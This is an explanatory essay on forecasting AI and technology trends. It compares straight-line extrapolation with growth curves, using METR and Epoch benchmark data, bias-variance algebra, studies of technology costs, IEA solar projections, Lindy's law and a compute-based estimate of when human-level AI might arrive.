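The reasoning split did best across three of the four measures. Reasoning systems showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other systems. Several accelerating curves also did well on any single measure, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

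Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. This could be because the benchmark gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not concentrated on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems, so it might have missed a real change. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and training has been most effective, so the acceleration may be smaller in other fields.

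### A worked step with METR's figures

A simplified version of one step shows how such a test works and how easily its result can change. Suppose a forecaster on 7 August 2025 has six TH1.1 horizons. Three are for non-reasoning systems: 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and 5 minutes for GPT-4o. The other three are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 minutes for o3, and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

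A line through the logarithms of all six doubles every 133 days. A line through the three reasoning systems doubles every 95 days. Here is how they do on two systems released in the next six months:

| System | Measured | Line through all six | Line through reasoning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 265 (0.3 doublings too low) | 504 (0.7 too high) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 388 (0.9 too low) | 859 (0.3 too high) |
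| Root mean square error | | 0.66 doublings | 0.50 doublings |

The reasoning line has a lower error than the single line. But if the scorer leaves out Opus 4.6, the single line has the lower error, 0.27 compared with 0.65. The single line also has the lower error, 0.22 compared with 0.84, if the scorer keeps Opus 4.6 but uses the 431-minute horizon from METR's private tasks.

This example uses only a few systems and combines figures from before and after METR's March correction. Epoch's result is more reliable because its test has more systems and many more steps. Still, Epoch's stability checks are meant to detect this kind of reversal, and dropping one observation at a time wouldn't reveal a problem with METR's measurements of several systems.

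### Hindsight and the number of independent tests

With an expanding window, each curve is fitted only to the scores available by a given date, but the person choosing the type of curve may already know what happened later. In January 2024, nobody fitting a curve to METR's data would have drawn a separate line for reasoning systems, because no company had released one. Even after o1-preview came out, the slope of a second line couldn't be estimated until there were at least two reasoning systems. Epoch included the split in 2026, when reasoning systems were already known to have mattered.

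The category is also somewhat unclear. Epoch acknowledges that, over the same few months, companies used more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained systems to write out their reasoning. The data can't show which of these changes caused the faster progress, so a forecaster trying to anticipate the next change doesn't know which one to watch.

The piecewise line involves less hindsight, since a statistical rule that someone could have announced in 2023 determines from the training data whether there is a break and where. When Korenblit added a similar bend to the statistical model behind *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the break fell in early 2024, months before o1-preview. The bent line got 64% of the weight when he combined it with a single line, but he described the two fits as almost equally good and said the result leaned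 toward the bent line.

The split is still useful for a forecast made today. Almost every leading system now uses reasoning, so forecasting with the split mostly means extending a straight line through the systems since late 2024, which is close to Hilton's rule of fitting an exponential to recent data for short forecasts. The split's success suggests that forecasters should have discarded the older data rather than added curvature.

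The test also has fewer independent trials than steps. Only four separate six-month periods fit between January 2024 and April 2026, and only two fit for the WeirdML index, because its first fit already used data up to January 2025. Consecutive windows share most of their data, so the jump from one important release appears as an error in several of them. The four measures also overlap, because they track many of the same systems. If reasoning systems caused one large change in late 2024, most of the evidence for the split comes from that single event.

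### What the comparison says about hyperbolic growth

For METR's data, Epoch's hyperbolic curve applies to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes it much more extreme than the hyperbolas in earlier forecasts. Suppose an ordinary hyperbola gives a horizon of 32 minutes one year before the date it reaches infinity. One month before that date, a twelfth of the time is left, so the horizon is twelve times as long, or 6.4 hours. If the logarithm rises twelvefold instead, the horizon goes from 2⁵ minutes to 2⁶⁰ minutes, which is more than two trillion years.

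On a logarithmic scale, the 1960 population formula's kind of growth and the AI 2027 curve both approach infinity far more slowly than this curve does, so a poor score for this curve would not count against either of them. Epoch's quadratic, when applied to the logarithm of the horizon, is the same as titotal's second curve, but none of the eight candidates matches his first.

METR's original paper compared an ordinary hyperbola with an exponential on systems released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison was in-sample and ended before most of the recent acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted newer data with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting the curve to METR's results hardly changed the range of plausible dates assumed at the start.

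A six-month test is also too short to settle the question. Six months after early 2025, titotal's two curves differ by only a fifth of a doubling, although one of them is heading for infinity. After two years they differ by almost two doublings. A forecaster who had published both curves in early 2025 could hope to tell them apart in early 2027, if METR could still measure the horizon to within a factor of two.

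## When a growth model beats a simple extrapolation

Adding a bend to a straight line lets a forecaster follow a trend that is speeding up or slowing down. But she has to estimate the bend from noisy data, and extrapolation magnifies any error in her estimate. The bend improves the forecast only if leaving it out would cause more error than estimating it does. Statisticians call these two errors bias and variance, and for a quadratic the comparison has an exact answer.

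### The cost of estimating a bend

Suppose the logarithm of some capability follows a + bt + ct², plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The algebra is easier if time is measured from the middle of the record. Call that u, and let q be the average of u² over the observations. The true curve becomes

y = A + Bu + c(u² − q) + noise

With evenly spaced observations, the three terms are uncorrelated over the record, so least squares gives the same A and B whether or not the forecaster includes the third term. The two forecasts therefore differ only in that term. Write D for the value of u² − q on the date she is forecasting. The line omits cD, which adds c²D² to its expected squared error. The quadratic uses an estimate of c, and the error in that estimate adds Var(ĉ)·D², where Var(ĉ) is the variance of the estimate. So the quadratic forecasts better only if

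c² > Var(ĉ)

D cancels, so the winner is the same at every forecast horizon. The margin changes with the horizon because D grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle of the record.

For n evenly spaced points over a span L, the variance is about 180σ²/(nL⁴), and the condition becomes

|c| > 13.4σ/(√n·L²)

Doubling the span with the same number of points cuts the threshold by 75%, while doubling the number of points cuts it by only 29%.

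With 15 measurements in doublings and σ = 0.5, the threshold for c is about 0.05 per year squared for a six-year record and about 0.43 for a two-year record. At the six-year threshold, the growth rate rises by 0.1 doublings per year each year. The formula assumes many points, and the exact thresholds for 15 are about an eighth lower. titotal's steadily accelerating curve for AI time horizons has c = 0.1, which is twice the six-year threshold but less than a quarter of the two-year one.

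The table shows what is at stake with the six-year record, in doublings:

| Forecast | Standard error added by the quadratic | Line's miss if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 year ahead | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 years ahead | 1.6 | 3.3 |

If the true trend is a straight line, a fitted line has a standard error of about 0.5 doublings three years ahead. Adding an unnecessary quadratic term introduces a further error of about 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three in the forecast quantity. With the two-year record, the quadratic term would add 6.8 doublings of error, a factor of more than 100.

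The forecaster has only an estimate of c, and noise makes the square of that estimate exceed c² by Var(ĉ) on average. To allow for this, she should prefer the quadratic only when her estimate is at least √2, or about 1.4, standard errors from zero. Even then, she will choose the quadratic about 16% of the time when the true trend is straight.

She can also average the two forecasts, which is the same as using half the estimated bend. The average adds (c² + Var(ĉ))·D²/4 to the squared error, which is less than either forecast adds on its own whenever c² is between a third of Var(ĉ) and three times Var(ĉ). At the threshold, where the line and the quadratic are equally good, averaging halves this added error.

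### Shared errors and breaks in the trend

The six-year threshold of 0.05 assumes that the 15 measurements have independent noise, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that they form five groups of three, and each group shares one error, perhaps because three AI systems took the same flawed tasks. Then there are only five independent observations, and the threshold rises to 0.08.

Errors can also accumulate. In a random walk, a lucky year raises the level permanently, and growth continues from there. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, the threshold for a record of L years is about √3·K/L^1.5. With K = 0.5 and six years of data, that is 0.06. The threshold no longer depends on the number of points, because extra measurements between the existing ones only trace the same random path in more detail. A forecaster who treats them as independent will become more confident with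 each addition in a bend that may be due to chance.

A change of regime does more damage, because the truth is no longer a quadratic. Suppose capability grows by one doubling a year for three years and then, after some breakthrough, by three doublings a year. A forecaster fits three curves at the end of the sixth year. Without any noise, their errors in doublings are:

| Forecast | Line through all six years | Quadratic | Line through the last three years |
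|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | 2.0 too low | 0.9 too high | 0 |
| 1 year ahead | 2.5 too low | 1.6 too high | 0 |
| 3 years ahead | 4.5 too low | 5.8 too high | 0 |

The quadratic forecasts better than the full line for about two years and worse after that, because it extrapolates the one-off speed-up. So the horizon matters when the curve has the wrong shape. A six-month test would have favoured the quadratic without testing its three-year forecasts.

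Discarding the first half of the record works best here, but it makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. With the same noise as before, a forecast three years ahead from the shorter line would have a standard error of about 1 doubling. That is worth accepting if the trend broke, but not if it didn't, since the full line would then have an error of only 0.5. Epoch AI's finding that a separate line for reasoning systems did best on most of its measures fits this pattern.

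### Contests across many series

The algebra shows when modeling a bend in the trend should improve a forecast, but not how often real trends meet that condition. Forecasters need competitions that test both methods on many series to find out.

In the broadest review, *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods increased the error by 27% on average. Green and Armstrong looked especially for conditions under which complexity helps, and they asked the researchers they cited to check their summaries.

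Their definition of "simple" limits what this shows about growth curves. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly don't count variables, so a quadratic would probably qualify. They also judged which methods were complex themselves, although they published their ratings, and one research team disagreed with how they had analysed the results of its paper.

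Complex methods did better in a later contest, the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series. The winning method combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network and beat a simple benchmark by nearly 10%. The network learned from many series at once, so it did not have to estimate all its parameters from one short series.

For technology, the closest test of extra parameters is Nagy, Farmer and colleagues' *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). It covers the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Nagy and colleagues repeatedly fitted six formulas to the data up to a given year and forecast the later years. Under Moore's law, as they defined it, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual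 production instead, and a fourth formula is Wright's law with a one-year lag. The other two each combine two predictors.

The two formulas that combine predictors did badly. The economist William Nordhaus's formula uses both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Its two predictors usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The other formula combines annual and cumulative production. Its errors grew faster with the horizon than those of Wright's law, which Nagy and colleagues attributed to overfitting from the extra parameter.

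Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend to 37,745 hindcast errors, and on that trend a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so it is more useful to know whether the forecast is for aluminium or computer memory than to know which of these formulas to fit.

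Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest rule more thoroughly. They took 53 technologies, estimated each one's average growth rate from five yearly changes in cost, and extended it from the latest value. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. If shocks accumulate independently, the expected squared error after τ years, using m yearly changes, is proportional to

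τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the growth rate. For a 20-year forecast, the total is 100 if the growth rate is estimated from five yearly changes and 45 if it is estimated from sixteen. The actual errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way but were larger, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by a similar one. Ignoring this tendency would have understated the squared errors by about half.

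The series were too short to estimate this persistence separately for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all 53. They knew this value was probably wrong for individual technologies, but they accepted the bias because separate estimates would have added even more variance. This is the same trade-off as with the bend.

In their tests, errors fell as they lengthened the fitting period to sixteen years, even though some of the series contained obvious breaks. Periods of up to 35 years, which only a few of the series were long enough to test, gave similar results. These findings suggest that discarding old data whenever a trend seems to have changed can make forecasts worse.

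Their sample does make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have applied that filter, because it uses data from the years she was trying to predict.

Simpler S-shaped curves also tend to forecast better than more complex ones. In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted 17 S-shaped curves to 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries, using 20 years of data and forecasting the last 10 or 11. Three curves significantly outperformed more flexible alternatives: the ordinary logistic, a version of it that starts from the latest observation, and the Gompertz curve, which levels off more gradually.

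The best choice may also depend on the data. After comparing nine growth curves, Young (1993) recommended choosing a curve from the characteristics of the series before fitting anything. Meade and Islam later sorted 29 models into three classes by when the inflection occurs. In simulations for *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, so they combined forecasts instead. The arithmetic of averaging a line with a quadratic shows why combining can work.

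Technology forecasters nevertheless use S-curves more than any other shape, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). This popularity doesn't show that S-curves forecast better than a straight line, and neither does a comparison that includes only S-curves.

### Five conditions for adding structure

Forecasters offer several reasons for using a growth model with more structure than a line. Each can help, but none is enough in every case:

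| Condition | How it can help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling known from outside the data | The data no longer have to locate it | The supposed ceiling is too low, or it moves |
| An inflection already passed | The data contain the bend | Different S-curves still imply different ceilings |
| A measured mechanism | It predicts how growth responds to an input | The input grows so smoothly that a time trend does as well |
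| A wide record | The bend's standard error shrinks | The record spans several regimes |
| A long horizon | A real bend has time to matter | So does a mistaken one |

A growth model can beat a simple extrapolation when the ceiling is known. A market share, for example, can't exceed 100%. If a forecaster fixes that ceiling, the logistic curve has two parameters left to estimate, the same number as an exponential, so modelling the slowdown adds none. Suppose a product's share goes from 10% to 20% in two years. An exponential predicts 40%, 80% and then 160% at two-year intervals. The logistic multiplies the odds by 2.25 each time, which gives 36%, 56% and 74%.

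A growth model beats a simple extrapolation only if its ceiling is real and near enough to affect the forecast. A curve at 1% of its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so knowing the ceiling won't improve next year's forecast. Ceilings can also move. Demand for business telephones in Britain depended on business confidence, so *Forecasting the development of the market for business telephones in the UK* (1996) compared fixed ceilings with ceilings set by economic variables.

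Sometimes a forecaster can work out the ceiling from the mechanism that drives the growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic, which a forecaster can model using the rate of spread, the chance of recovery and the number of people still susceptible. In the standard model, if each early case infects two others, the number of people infected at once peaks when half the population is no longer susceptible, and about 80% eventually catch the disease. The forecaster can calculate this while cases are still rising exponentially. But the calculation assumes that people keep mixing as before, and people usually change how they mix during a serious epidemic.

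**The inflection has already passed.** Bewley and Griffiths (2003), in *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market*, compared 12 models of the CD's share of music sales in 12 countries. CDs are an unusually clean test because no other major format appeared during the period and relative prices hardly changed. It wasn't clear from the 1984–1990 data that the market had reached its inflection, but with data to 1996, the final level was fairly easy to estimate.

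Bewley and Griffiths still found that estimated ceilings and forecasts could be extremely sensitive to the choice of model. One reason is that S-curves reach their inflection, where growth is fastest, at different fractions of the ceiling. A logistic curve reaches it at 50% and a Gompertz curve at about 37%. If a forecaster knows that growth was fastest at a level of 100, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 200 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of 272. She needs data from well beyond the inflection to choose between them.

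Bewley and Griffiths preferred a flexible logistic from the same family that had done poorly on telephones. The extra flexibility may have helped because the CD market was so undisturbed. In the telephone market, prices were falling and new services were appearing, and Bewley and Griffiths note that the graph of telephone demand in Meade and Islam's study didn't show a clear S-shape. Even for CDs, the curve held only until music downloads began to replace them. The CD's share then fell, which a curve that only rises can't reproduce.

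Wright's law predicts a product's price from measured cumulative production rather than from the date, because companies should learn to make it more cheaply by making more of it. Suppose the price has fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which has doubled every two years. An exponential trend in time would fit those past prices equally well. But if cumulative production then doubles only every four years, Wright's law predicts that the price after eight years will be 64% of today's, while the time trend predicts 41%.

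So the mechanism is most useful when its input departs from its usual path. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, made this precise using 51 products. If Wright's law is true, its expected squared error is proportional to

τ + (τ²/m) × r_f²/(s² + r_p²)

where r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and future, and s is the standard deviation of past growth. If production always grows at the same rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the one for a simple time trend. If past growth varied so much that s = r_p, and the average stays the same, the fraction falls to one half. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the total then drops from 30 to 20.

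Most products in the data had smooth, roughly exponential growth in production, so the two methods performed similarly. The comparison also favored Wright's law, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production. A real forecaster has to predict production too, and any errors carry over into the price forecast.

Falling costs could also be causing the rise in production, rather than the reverse, because lower prices lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues also cite research in which costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially. A forecaster needs to know the direction of cause and effect to predict what would happen if a government subsidised production, but not to make a forecast that assumes business as usual.

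A mechanism doesn't have to be exact to improve a forecast. In the quadratic example, suppose the bend is fixed at a value c₀ taken from theory instead of being estimated from the data. The forecast then beats the line if c₀ has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the true c in magnitude. A theory that bends the curve in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse.

Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over long periods find superexponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The random-walk threshold shows how both can be true. With yearly shocks of 0.5 doublings, the threshold is about 0.01 for a 20-year record and 0.0009 for a century, so an acceleration of c = 0.002 would be clear only in the longer record. Over the century, it would add 0.4 doublings to the yearly growth rate. But it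 would add only about 0.6 doublings to the ten-year forecast error of a line fitted to 20 years of data, when random shocks and the uncertain growth rate would already cause a typical error of 1.9. The exponential would therefore still give the better ten-year forecast, even though it is wrong over the long run.

A long forecast may need a growth model more than a short one does, but a long horizon doesn't make the bend in the trend any easier to estimate. The evidence is mixed. In the study of 62 technologies, the formula combining annual and cumulative production did worst at long horizons. But Farmer and Lafond found signs that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than their extrapolations predicted. A small downward bend might have improved those forecasts, although few of their series were long enough to test this.

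### Solar forecasts that levelled off too early

In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2018 World Energy Outlook, annual additions of solar power declined to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 593 GW in 2024.

An exponential forecast would have been far more accurate. Annual additions were roughly 7 GW in 2008 and 100 GW in 2018. Continuing that growth rate for six more years gives about 490 GW for 2024, 17% too low. Holding additions at 100 GW gives a forecast 83% too low.

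Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found in 2016 that the agency's five-year forecasts for renewable energy had repeatedly shown growth dropping in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate. Actual growth had increased in every year of the previous decade. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's 2021 forecast of that year's wind and solar additions was nearly 40% higher than the forecast it had made a year earlier, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than it expected.

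In pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer (2025) describe their research group's analysis of every Outlook published from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. Even the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, only 11% above what the world added in 2024. Total demand changes slowly, so a cautious forecast of it is rarely far off, but the same caution leads to large errors when forecasting something that doubles every two or three years.

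The IEA's projections were scenarios conditional on government policy. The main one assumed that governments would keep existing policies and renew them when they expired. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that this assumption doesn't explain the flat line, because if policy had been driving exponential growth, keeping the same policies should have allowed some growth to continue.

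Koomey also points to a measured mechanism that the projections seemed to neglect. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world had installed about 500 GW by 2018 and then added a constant 100 GW a year for 20 years. Cumulative production would have grown fivefold, and the cost would have fallen by 40–50%. It would be strange if annual sales did not rise after such a fall in cost.

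He suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much variable power an electricity grid can absorb. Such limits exist in principle, so this ceiling would come from outside the data. But nobody had measured the limit, and the model apparently applied it from the first year of every projection, even though it hadn't visibly slowed growth before.

Solar is only one technology, and people remember it because the forecasts failed so badly. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. A forecaster who concluded from solar that clean energy always gets cheaper faster than experts expect would have been wrong about nuclear power. The safer conclusion is that an agency that has wrongly predicted an immediate slowdown several years in a row should change its model before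 predicting another.

### Trends that nobody can explain

A forecaster with neither a mechanism nor a ceiling can still fall back on Lindy's law, as Astral Codex Ten does for AI. The law assumes that we are looking at a trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years so far and will last D years in total, then the fraction T/D is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It will last at least x more years if D is more than T + x, which means that T/D is less than T/(T + x). The probability of that is

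T/(T + x)

The median remaining life therefore equals the trend's age, while the mean is infinite.

The physicist J. Richard Gott used this reasoning on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His 50% interval for how much longer it would stand was about 3 to 24 years, and the wall fell 20 years later. This one success is hardly evidence for the method, since the interval had a 50% chance of being right.

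The rule can turn a simple extrapolation into a probability forecast. If a trend is seven years old and growth stops completely when it ends, the median forecast follows the trend for seven more years and then goes flat. The trend has a 10% chance of ending within a ninth of its current age, or about nine months, so the forecast's 10th percentile follows the trend for that long and then goes flat. A growth model that predicts when the trend will bend should be able to beat this forecast on a proper score.

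The weakest assumption is that nothing is special about the moment of observation. People tend to study a trend because it has just produced something remarkable, so they may be more likely to study it near its peak. The argument also assumes we don't know how long such things normally last. We know enough about human ageing to say that a 90-year-old probably won't live to 180. A radioactive atom doesn't age, so its chance of decaying tomorrow is the same however long it has existed.

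AI progress might be closer to the case of the 90-year-old. It has depended on exponentially growing spending on chips and electricity, and each year uses up more of the available money and power than the last. Astral Codex Ten accepts that forecasters know something about these inputs and that a good model of them should take priority over the rule, which is only for people who reject such models.

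According to its essay, anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level should either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't use Lindy's law. That is fair, but the law doesn't justify certainty that AI will reach that level either. It gives a seven-year trend only an even chance of lasting another seven years, and it doesn't indicate whether the trend will then slow down or speed up. The essay applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", which includes both.

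### Tasks with no trend to extend

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation on its own is a poor guide to AI because it needs a past trend to extend. He accepts that it is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. He objects to relying on it for tasks they can't yet do, which he expects to account for most of AI's future economic value.

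A benchmark on which every system scores near zero shows no trend, even if systems are approaching the point where scores start to rise quickly. A straight line through such scores might put success decades or centuries away. As a warning, Erdil cites a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of important AI capabilities. It omitted question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, all of which were prominent by 2025.

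Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, then assumes that automating 23% of those would be worthwhile and would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but he expects AI to take on many tasks outside that 20%.

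Erdil's alternative begins with the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do the tasks. He estimates that companies already have enough computing power to match a brain's operation and lifetime learning, and enough data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most about 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. He estimates that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between that amount and 10⁴⁵ on a logarithmic scale. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16–20% chance of reaching the amount needed. He halves the upper figure to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argues that the true probability should be significantly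 higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Nearly all of that number comes from assuming that each power of ten is equally likely. The upper limit comes from physics, and the real requirement could be far below it. If Erdil had used an upper limit of 10³⁵, the same method would have given 33–60% before the discount. The calculation shows that human-level AI by 2030 can't be dismissed, but it is too sensitive to this choice to give a precise probability.

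His historical examples also differ from the growth curves that Epoch and METR fit, because few of them involved a measured trend. In most, people assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their time. The examples are good evidence that the list of things AI can do will grow, but they don't show that extending a trend line for a well-measured capability gives bad forecasts.

The two methods therefore suit different questions. A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in time horizons on software tasks for another year, and reason about resources to forecast progress on a robotics task that no system can do yet. Once systems begin to succeed at that task, she can start to measure a trend, but with only a few results, fitting a bend will usually make her forecast worse.
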